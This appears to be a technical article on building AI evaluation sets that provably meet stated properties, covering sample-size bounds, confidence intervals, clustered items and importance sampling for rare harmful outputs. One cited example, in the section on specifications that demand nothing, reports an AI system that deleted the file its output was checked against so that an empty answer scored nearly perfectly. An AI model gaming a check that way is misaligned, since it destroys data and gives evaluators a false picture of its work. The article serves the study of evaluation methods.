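# Constructing AI evaluation sets that provably meet a specified property

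## What it means for an evaluation set to provably meet a property

An evaluation set is a finite collection of test items used to learn how an AI system behaves. Each item consists of an input, such as a question or a task on a simulated computer, and a rule for scoring the output. Evaluation sets include public benchmarks and red-team sets, whose items try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour. People mostly build these sets by judgement, collecting material that looks relevant and removing faulty items. Readers then have to trust the builder that the set is broad enough and hard enough.

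The alternative is to first write the requirement as an exact statement, called a specification, and then prove that the set satisfies it. "Prove" can mean different things. A mathematician may show that a suitable set exists without showing how to find it (an existence result). A builder may draw items at random and show that the draw yields a suitable set with high probability. The builder may also follow an efficient deterministic procedure that outputs a suitable set every time (an explicit construction), or check a finished set against the specification. A claim that a benchmark "provably" meets a property could rest on any of these, but an existence result alone doesn't give the builder a set to run.

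The running example is an assistant that answers questions about medication doses. Its developers list ten factors that might affect whether an answer is right: the language of the question, the patient's age band, the phrasing, the class of drug, how the drug is taken, kidney function, the unit of measurement, who is asking, what other medicines the patient takes, and how late in the conversation the question comes. Each factor has four values, which makes $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. An item is one concrete question under one combination, together with the range of doses that counts as correct. The task family is the set of all items that the conclusions are meant to cover, which here is every dose question that can arise under those combinations.

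### Properties of a set and conclusions about a system

"This set contains every pair of factor values" is a statement about the set, and anyone with the list of items can verify it. Using it to draw a conclusion about the assistant, such as "this assistant gets fewer than 1% of dose questions wrong," requires a further premise, called a linking assumption, which is easy to leave unstated.

Ten factors with four values each give 720 pairs of values. Suppose a set of 40 items contains all 720, and the assistant passes every item. Any three factors have 64 combinations of values between them, so 40 items must miss at least 24 of these. Suppose also that the assistant fails on exactly one missed combination, such as questions in Spanish about an infant with impaired kidneys. If all combinations are equally likely, it fails 1 question in 64, or about 1.6%. The set has the property its builder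 proved, but it would be wrong to conclude that the assistant has no faults. That conclusion would follow if every fault depended on at most two factors and showed up whenever the offending values occurred together, but checking the set can't establish this because it is an assumption about the assistant.

Examining the items inside an evaluation set more closely also doesn't show how a model performs outside it. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies a filter that picks documents from a large corpus for human review. It proves that labels from the selected pool cannot support any useful bound on how much relevant material the filter left behind. Whatever the true labels are, changing them so that every excluded document is relevant would leave the reviewers' data the same, so a valid bound must allow for that possibility.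 The same argument applies to wrong answers in place of relevant documents. Without further assumptions, a model with a perfect score on a hand-picked set could still fail on everything outside it.

Random sampling provides another kind of link. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that estimates from independent random draws need no assumption about how the model works inside. The evaluator must instead assume that the questions of interest follow the distribution they sampled.

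In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its statistical guidance AI 800-3 in *New Report*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). NIST's analysis of 22 large language models gave wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, because those intervals also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a single run can support the claim that one model beats another on the set without establishing that it does so on similar questions.

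### A vocabulary for conclusions about systems

Wu and colleagues formalize these ideas. They start with a model $f$ in a model class $F$, the set of possible systems over which a guarantee is supposed to hold. The class might contain trained checkpoints of a language model, or all Boolean circuits up to some size. The evaluator can query $f$ but cannot retrain it or look inside it, a setting called black-box testing.

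A task is a pair $t = (Q_t, \varphi_t)$, where $Q_t$ is a probability distribution over inputs and $\varphi_t$ is a judge. (Wu and colleagues use "item" for the bare input and place the scoring rule in the task.) The evaluator draws an input $I$ from $Q_t$, the model $f$ produces an output $O$, and the judge assigns the pair a response $L = \varphi_t(I, O)$. For example, $L$ could be 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a correct one. The evaluator sees only $L$. The average response, $\mu_t(f) = \mathbb{E}[L]$, is the task risk. With a pass/fail judge that scores failures as 1, the task risk is the failure rate.

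A task family $T$ is the possibly infinite set of tasks that may come up in deployment. A capability is any quantity $C_T(f)$ that depends only on the distributions of model $f$'s responses to the tasks in $T$. Examples are the risk profile, which lists the risk on every task, and the worst-case risk, which is the largest of those risks. In the dose example, each of the 1,048,576 combinations can count as a task. An assistant that always fails on 1% of the combinations and never fails on the others has an average failure rate of 1% and a worst-case risk of 100%. "Reliable on dose questions" therefore defines a capability only once someone chooses a summary, such as the average or the worst case.

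An evaluation protocol has two parts: a rule that selects the queries $I_1, \dots, I_n$, and an estimator that turns the recorded responses into an estimate $\hat{C}$. The rule may be random. It may also be adaptive, choosing each query in the light of earlier responses. The protocol $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-evaluates the capability over $F$ if, for every $f \in F$,

$$\Pr\big(d(\hat{C}, C_T(f)) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

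where $d$ measures the distance between the estimate and the truth. A fixed evaluation set is the plainest protocol of all, with every query settled in advance. If the model is deterministic too, nothing random remains, and the probability is either 0 or 1.

In this definition, ε is the permitted error of an estimate. In a requirement to catch bad systems, ε usually means the smallest failure rate that the set must detect, which is the more useful sense for someone building a set. In both cases, δ is the probability that a random procedure yields a set or a conclusion that does not meet the specification.

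The guarantee must hold for every $f \in F$, and Wu and colleagues show that for some rule-like capabilities no feasible number of black-box queries is enough to establish this, even when $F$ contains only fairly small circuits. They also assume that the evaluator knows the task family completely. The developers of the dose assistant don't, and they rely on someone's judgment that the ten chosen factors are the right ones. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that certification claims state the assumptions about the task family under which they hold.

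### Four kinds of property

Most requirements for evaluation sets are about coverage, difficulty, detection of bad systems, or representativeness. The table gives one example of each for the dose assistant. All four examples use the same task family, $S$ is the evaluation set, and $D$ is a stated distribution over dose questions. The numerical limits are illustrative.

| Kind | Checkable statement | Model class | ε and δ |
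|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $S$ has at most 40 items, and each of the 720 pairs of factor values appears in at least one of them. | None | No ε; δ = 0 once someone has checked the list |
| Difficulty | Every system in $F$ fails at least 30% of $S$, and a panel of pharmacists answers every item correctly. | A named list of current assistants, or a mathematical class | No ε; δ = 0 if every system is deterministic and someone has run or reasoned through them all |
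| Detection | Every system in $F$ with a failure rate of at least ε under $D$ fails at least one item of $S$. | All systems whose faults have a stated form | ε = 1%; δ = 0 for a proven set, perhaps 5% for a random one |
| Representativeness | For every system in $F$, the share of $S$ that it fails is within 0.5 percentage points of its failure rate under $D$. | Any class fixed before the draw | No ε, but a margin of 0.5 points; δ = 5% over the random choice of $S$ |

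A set with the detection property is a hitting set. An anti-checker set is a small set on which every system in a class fails at least a fixed share of the items, as in the difficulty row.

These properties are less independent than they look in the table. Representativeness to within 0.5 points implies detection at 1%, because a system with a failure rate of 1% must then fail at least 0.5% of the set, and so at least one item. Detection does not imply representativeness, because a hitting set may consist entirely of rare traps. A good system may fail one or two of them, and the share it fails is a poor estimate of its ordinary failure rate. But if a system in $F$ passes every item in a hitting set, its failure rate is below ε. Pair coverage implies detection only when every system in $F$ has faults that depend on at most two factors. This is the earlier linking assumption, stated as a condition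 on $F$.

Difficulty depends on who is answering, so a claim about it needs a specified model class more than builders tend to admit. When NIST estimated question difficulty for its 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Human solving times can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses cybersecurity challenges that evaluators had graded by how long the first human team took to solve them. Some cryptography challenges require a long brute-force computation, so a team may see the solution at once and still submit late.

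A tolerance also needs a stated denominator. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a case in which 1% of all documents are relevant and an audit certifies that the relevant documents the filter missed make up at most 0.5% of the corpus. The filter could still have missed half of the relevant documents. Similarly, if 1% of the questions put to the dose assistant concern infants, it could get half of those wrong and still have a failure rate of only 0.5% over all questions.

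### The order of the quantifiers

Three claims about detection sound nearly alike and differ a great deal in strength:

1. For every bad system there is an item that exposes it.
2. There is one set, of at most $m$ items, that exposes every bad system.
3. This procedure outputs such a set, in a feasible amount of time.

The first claim is almost trivial, because a system with a positive failure rate fails some item by definition. That item may differ between systems, and a tester who could name it would already know the fault. The second claim requires a single set, chosen in advance, that works for every system. The set's size must be limited, because otherwise the whole task family would qualify.

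A toy model class illustrates the difference. Suppose only 40 bad dose assistants are possible, one for each value of each of the ten factors. Each fails whenever its factor takes that value and is otherwise correct, so its failure rate is 25% when all combinations are equally likely. Claim 1 is obvious. Claim 2 holds with $m = 4$. The first item sets all ten factors to their first value, the second sets them all to their second value, and so on. These four items contain all 40 values, and three items could not, since every factor has four values. Claim 3 also holds, because this rule for choosing the items is the procedure. For richer classes, claim 2 can be proved without proving claim 3. A classical counting argument shows that short, reliable tests exist for enormous classes, but it doesn't construct any.

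The order of the quantifiers also matters when the set is drawn at random. Suppose we draw 11 items at random for the toy class. Any given bad assistant escapes with probability $0.75^{11}$, about 4.2%, so the draw catches each one with probability at least 95%. But the probability that a single draw catches all 40 is only about 16%. The definition from Wu and colleagues gives the weaker guarantee, with "for every $f$" outside the probability. That is enough when there is one assistant and its developers fixed it before the draw. A health service that reuses one set on every supplier's product, or publishes it and lets suppliers tune against it, needs the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the set works for all of $F$ simultaneously. In the toy class, the buyer can also draw a set and check whether all 40 values appear, which shows for certain whether that set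 catches every bad assistant. Few realistic model classes allow such an easy check.

### Specifications that demand nothing

A specification can be exact and checkable but still worthless, because a useless set satisfies it. The simplest example is a specification that requires only coverage. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a document filter that selects everything always meets such a requirement, whatever the corpus and whatever counts as relevant. They therefore look for the filter with the lowest review cost whose certified miss stays below a target. Coverage specifications for evaluation sets need a similar constraint. A million-item list of dose questions can contain every combination of conditions, but nobody will ever run it, so the coverage row above sets a limit of 40 items.

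Difficulty can be met trivially in the opposite way, by writing items that have no right answer. If an item requires a dose by weight but omits the weight, and its answer key is an arbitrary number of milligrams, every assistant will fail it. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate a computer while the state of an application changes under them, blocks this with an admission test. A reference policy must solve a task both in its clean form and after the change, and a deliberately deficient policy must solve the clean form and fail the changed one. The first condition shows that the task has a solution, and the second shows that the change, rather than some unrelated obstacle, defeats the weaker policy. In its supplementary environments, *EnvOS* runs 389 executable assertions of this and other kinds before any evaluation begins. It describes the result as a "bounded certifier",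 not a proof that an admitted evaluation is sound overall. That description seems right, since the discrimination condition covers, in the terms used here, a model class with two members.

A scoring rule that fails every output satisfies detection trivially, because it detects every bad system, but it also fails every good one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A specification has to require both, since a rule that fails everything is trivially sound and a rule that passes everything is complete. Unsound rules occur in practice. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the score depended on whether the output matched the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, returned an empty string and got a nearly perfect score.

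A careless choice of model class or distribution causes the same problem less visibly. If $F$ contains no system with a failure rate of ε or more, then every set, even the empty one, is a hitting set for $F$. If $D$ is defined as the uniform distribution over the items of $S$, then $S$ is perfectly representative, but only in the sense that benchmark accuracy equals itself. The phrase "the population of similar questions" has a milder version of this problem, because generalized accuracy has no definite value until someone specifies which questions count as similar and how to weight them.

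### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance covers the right concerns but mostly sets no criteria that can be checked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to "consider coverage across the space of relevant tasks" and to consider whether the range of difficulty suits the intended use, but it sets no threshold for either. The document is for people choosing among existing evaluations and explicitly leaves out how to build one. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In January 2026, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a draft for public comment, and it calls the practices preliminary.

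Practitioners come closer to stating the problem. Gekker and colleagues want a cybersecurity suite to vary the type of vulnerability, the context of the attack and technical details such as the programming language. They also want each item to come with a full mapping of the outputs that would pass, so that a system cannot pass by a route easier than the item's stated difficulty. They ask but do not answer how anyone could verify that a suite has enough similar challenges that a system failing all of them would, with high probability, be unable to find other vulnerabilities of that type. That question would become a specification if it included a distribution, a model class and an error probability δ.

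Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 34% even specify which risks they leave uncovered, while 81% test only predefined, already known risks. They also found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass/fail proportions, which they advise calling observed frequencies rather than probabilities. The word "probability" suggests a claim about deployment that the benchmark results do not justify.

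China has gone furthest towards requirements that an inspector could check. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654), took effect on November 1, 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site, a provider needs test questions covering 31 categories of safety risk and a bank of at least 500 questions that its system should refuse. The system must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions sampled from that bank. It must also refuse no more than 5% of 300 questions sampled from a second bank of at least 500 legitimate questions, so a system that refuses everything would fail. These counts are easy to verify, but on their own they don't constrain how hard the questions are or how closely they resemble what users ask. A provider could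 fill each bank with 500 very easy questions.

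## Drawing items at random: how many are needed and what they prove

The simplest guarantee concerns a single system that its developers finalized before anyone drew the items. Suppose a health service wants to know whether the dose assistant's failure rate is below 1%. It draws items independently from a distribution $D$ over dose questions, perhaps a large log of what clinicians asked last year.

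### The chance of missing a fault

An assistant with failure rate ε passes one random item with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and it passes $n$ independent items with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep the chance of missing the fault at or below δ, the evaluator needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Since $1-\varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, a set of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ items is always large enough, and for small $\varepsilon$ this is close to the exact number. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 5% and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/\varepsilon$. The exact formula gives 299 items for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

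The size of the task family doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 items are enough whether there are a million possible questions or a trillion. Lowering δ requires few extra items compared with lowering ε. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at a 1% failure rate raises the number from 299 to 459, while a tenfold smaller ε requires about ten times as many items.

A rule that requires a perfect score can reject good systems, because even they sometimes fail an item. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 items. If the health service instead draws 473 items and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this assistant drops to about 8%, while an assistant with a 1% failure rate still has less than a 5% chance of passing. The service has to choose between these rules before it sees any results.

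Estimating a failure rate precisely takes more items than detecting a high one, because the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. For a margin of 0.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives about 1,500 items if the true rate is near 1% and about 38,000 if it is near 50%.

### What an observed count proves

The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when $n$ items produce no failures. Solving $(1-p)^n = \delta$ gives a bound of $1-\delta^{1/n}$, and any higher failure rate would have produced zero failures with probability less than $\delta$. With zero failures in 520 items, the 95% bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 items. For 95% confidence, the bound is roughly $3/n$ because $\ln 20$ is close to 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this shortcut, known as the rule of three, for medical readers in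 1983.

When there are failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning. For $k$ failures in $n$ items, its one-sided upper bound is the rate $p_U$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

$p_U$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability δ. With one failure in 520 items instead of none, the 95% bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.9%. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end, so its upper end after zero failures in 520 is 0.71%. The method is exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, so whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it with probability at most δ. That probability describes the procedure over repeated draws. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being under 0.57%, which would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

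Evaluators more often use the normal approximation. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these standard errors for language model evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using them on small sets. For pass/fail scores the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ is the number of items. With no failures it equals zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true failure rate were known exactly.

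Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. That figure averages over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it overstates coverage at the low failure rates that matter in safety work. With a true failure rate of 1%, a set of 100 items contains no failures 37% of the time. The interval is then the single point zero, which misses the true rate, so coverage at this failure rate is at most 63%.

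For general use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. If the aim is a guarantee, the extra width seems worth accepting. After zero failures in 520 items, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 0.52%, but a system with a failure rate just above that would still show zero failures 6.7% of the time, which exceeds the promised 5% error probability. Many builders don't choose an interval at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

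All these bounds apply to the recorded failure rate, which can differ from the true rate. If a language model judge overlooks half of the wrong doses, a recorded rate just below 1% could mean a true rate of nearly 2%. Statistical tests on a judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of false positives from such tests was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". He recommends having people label a small random sample, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and including both the correction and its uncertainty in the final interval.

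### How much a clean result should change one's mind

An upper bound doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours a safe system over an unsafe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out. The paper is a July preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, and it claims no new mathematics. It compares two hypotheses: the system has an elevated harm rate $p$, or it has an acceptable rate $rp$, with $r$ usually set to one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

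$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n,$$

and it is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds that the system is the unsafe one. With 520 prompts and $p = 1\%$, a clean result divides those odds by about 14. With $p = 0.1\%$ it multiplies them by 0.77, which is hardly any change. The rarer the harm, the less its absence shows.

How small the ratio must be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start at even odds, the odds of the unsafe one must fall to 1 to 100 before release makes sense. The table gives Kaur's calculations of how many clean, independent trials various standards require when $r$ is one half.

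| Standard for a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unsafe hypothesis fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of missing this harm rate is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Now suppose nobody can run more than $N_{\max}$ trials. If τ is the likelihood ratio that the standard demands, such as 1/10 for a tenfold fall, a clean result can meet it only when the harm rate is above about

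$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 trials and the weakest standard in the table, this boundary is about 0.0014%, or 14 per million. Demanding a hundredfold fall raises it to about 92 per million. Kaur argues that below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence. The boundary depends on the budget, the standard and the pair of hypotheses, all of which a builder can state in advance. A more sensitive scoring rule also helps because it records more failures, which raises the rate the test has to detect.

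Kaur then compares eight public evaluation suites at an assumed harm rate of 1%. All but XSTest, which has 250 prompts, have at least the 299 that the 5% standard requires. At 0.1%, none is large enough. A system with that harm rate would have a 59% chance of answering all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a harmful response, and a 12% chance of doing the same on the 2,100 questions in SafetyBench, the largest suite.

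The suites are much worse at comparing systems. If one system has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per system. These figures compare only the sizes of the suites. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a system refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so having no failures on either would not bound the rate of harmful answers.

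Kaur intends this partly as a defence of benchmarks. She accepts the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for comparing systems, and the finding by Broomfield and colleagues that safe behaviour often fails to carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure. She also accepts Miller's warning about wide intervals. But she disagrees with people who conclude from these criticisms that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean result at a 1% harm rate is substantial evidence, and by her figures it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm.

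The last comparison is weaker than it looks. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, the unsafe hypothesis predicts about five harms and the safe one between two and three, so even one observed harm favours the safe hypothesis, as Kaur herself points out. The suspected rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for one harm to favour the unsafe hypothesis and for no harms to favour the safe one more strongly.

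Her arithmetic refutes the claim that benchmarks can show nothing, but it doesn't answer the critics she cites, because it assumes what they dispute. The formula assumes approximately independent trials at rate $p$, and for the conclusion to cover deployment, $p$ must be the rate in deployment. People who write suites by hand usually don't draw the prompts from any stated distribution, and they often write many prompts from one template.

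### Items that are not independent

Suppose the health service writes 30 questions and has a language model paraphrase them until each has ten versions. The set has 300 items, and the assistant passes them all. If the assistant always treats the ten versions of a question alike, the service has tested only 30 questions, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent questions would give.

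Usually the truth lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians use the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ten versions per question and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 items are worth about 158 independent ones. Putting 158 into the formula for a clean result gives an upper bound of 1.9%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes variances and not the probability of seeing zero failures. A beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, gives about 1.4% here. Both are clearly worse than the 1% that the service would have reported.

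Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives an effective number of a little over 1,000. MGSM translates 250 school mathematics problems into several languages to make 2,500 questions. Its ratio was 1.88, so it is equivalent to about 700 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. A builder can't guess ρ from a set's format and should estimate it from the results.

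That estimate is unreliable when clusters are few. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard correction. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, normal intervals failed on small clustered sets even after the correction, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every size. Drawing only one item per template is safer because it avoids the problem. Many people ignore the problem, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small.

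Asking the same question repeatedly also creates clusters. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 held-out prompts, and its model card reported that four prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, this gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one such response in five. Users receive single responses, and the rate for those can't be calculated from the published figures. If ε is defined over both the question and the random answer, one answer to each of 299 fresh questions gives the full guarantee at 1%. Extra answers to old questions reduce the noise in each question's score, but they can't reveal a fault on a question that isn't in the set.

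### When users ask different questions

The bounds so far assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the test items. Let $Q$ be the test distribution and $P$ the distribution in deployment. Kaur points out that if $P$ and $Q$ differ enough, a system can pass any realistic number of test items and still fail almost every user.

She compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The log contains mostly ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle the question. Small differences in wording can also matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal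 and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request without any hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

A builder can transfer a bound from $Q$ to $P$ by assuming a limit on how much they differ. If no question is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most $W$ times the rate under $Q$. Zero failures in 520 items gives a bound of about 0.57% under $Q$, so with $W = 5$ the bound in deployment is about 2.9%. Alternatively, the builder can assume a limit on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of questions, and add that limit to the bound. If the limit is two percentage points, 0.57% becomes 2.57%. Running more items reduces the 0.57% but not the two points added to it. Either assumption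 has to come from knowledge of the users.

### Choosing where to draw the items

When the evaluator knows how common each kind of question is, drawing purely at random wastes some of that knowledge. Stratified sampling divides the task family into groups, called strata, draws items at random within each one, and combines the results according to each stratum's share of $D$. If the number of items in each stratum is proportional to its share, the chance of missing a failure rate ε is never more than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so 299 items still suffice at 1%. (The reason is that $\ln(1-x)$ is a concave function.)

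The greater benefit is that the evaluator can draw extra items where it wants a separate conclusion. If 1% of questions concern infants, a plain draw of 299 items contains about three of them, but a 1% bound for infants alone requires 299 infant items. Suppose the service wants such a bound for each of the four age bands, with at most a 5% chance that any of the four is wrong. It can allow each bound a 1.25% chance of error, which requires 437 items per band, or 1,748 in total.

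The best way to split items among strata when estimating an overall rate is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number of items proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. The evaluator doesn't know those standard deviations before testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by first running a smaller model on the whole pool and measuring how much its repeated answers disagree. Across several benchmarks, this saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average. The estimate of the overall rate is unbiased even if the smaller model estimates the standard deviations badly, because the draw within each stratum is still random. But it estimates the score on the existing pool, which may not match the score in deployment if the pool is unrepresentative.

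In importance sampling, the evaluator draws each question $z$ from a proposal distribution $q$ that favours likely failures, then multiplies the result by $p(z)/q(z)$, the ratio of the question's probability under the true distribution $p$ to its probability under $q$. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under $p$, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every question that $p$ does.

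Suppose the service suspects that the dose assistant's faults concern infants, who are the subject of 1% of questions. It draws half the items from infant questions and half from the rest, so an infant failure has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and any other failure has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the assistant fails 40% of infant questions and nothing else, its overall failure rate is 0.4%, and importance sampling estimates that rate as precisely as plain sampling does with about 62 times as many items. If the suspicion is wrong and the same number of failures all occur on other questions, importance sampling needs about twice as many items as plain sampling. The loss is no larger because half the items still come from those other questions.

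Much recent work applies this to the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but with 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% produced at least one. To estimate small probabilities of a harmful answer, they altered the model's internal activations to make such answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to correct for the alteration. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

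For rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a modified copy of the model to serve as the proposal (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They tested the method on two small models, using events as rare as one in a billion whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the simplest kind of event, at probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even including the computation used for training.

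These results seem to get past Kaur's boundary, since they measure rates too low to measure with any feasible number of direct trials. However, the testing is no longer black-box, because the evaluator needs the model's internals or at least the exact probability of each answer. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also needs this access. It avoids a separate proposal by sampling from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

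The estimates also give a weaker guarantee than a Clopper-Pearson bound. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce, the few samples that contain it get very large weights, and most runs miss it and underestimate the failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search over inputs often find no triggering input for the rarest targets, and so give an estimate of zero. That estimate puts no upper bound on the failure rate unless the evaluator can also bound the size of the weights.

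### Several deployment environments at once

A limit on the weights is also what makes it possible to test for several kinds of user together. Suppose hospitals, pharmacies and telephone advice lines all use the dose assistant and ask different mixtures of questions. The service wants its failure rate in each of $m$ such environments, every estimate to be within ε of the truth, and a chance of at most δ that any estimate misses. (Here ε is the permitted error of an estimate.)

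Testing each environment separately takes on the order of $m\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ items. Wu and colleagues prove that when the environments have nothing in common, no method can use substantially fewer. In their worst case, each environment consists of a single question, which the system fails with probability either slightly above or slightly below one half, chosen independently for each question. Determining whether the probability is above or below one half takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers to that question, and answers to other questions give no information about it. At least one question gets no more than $1/m$ of the answers, so the total must be at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment still requires this many items, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment that is.

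Overlap changes the answer, since a question that both hospitals and pharmacies ask can count towards both estimates. To measure overlap, Wu and colleagues look for a single proposal distribution $q$ that is reasonably close to all the environments $p_1, \dots, p_m$ at once. They define the χ²-radius as

$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i \,\|\, q), \qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

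The χ² divergence is the variance of the importance weights when the items come from $q$. The radius $V$ is therefore the largest variance in any environment, using the $q$ that makes this maximum as small as possible. If all the environments are identical, $V = 0$. If they share no questions, the best $q$ is an equal mixture, each environment's weight is $m$ on its own questions, and $V = m-1$. If some $q$ keeps every weight at or below 2, then $V$ is at most 1, however many environments there are.

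Their theorem is that a number of items on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

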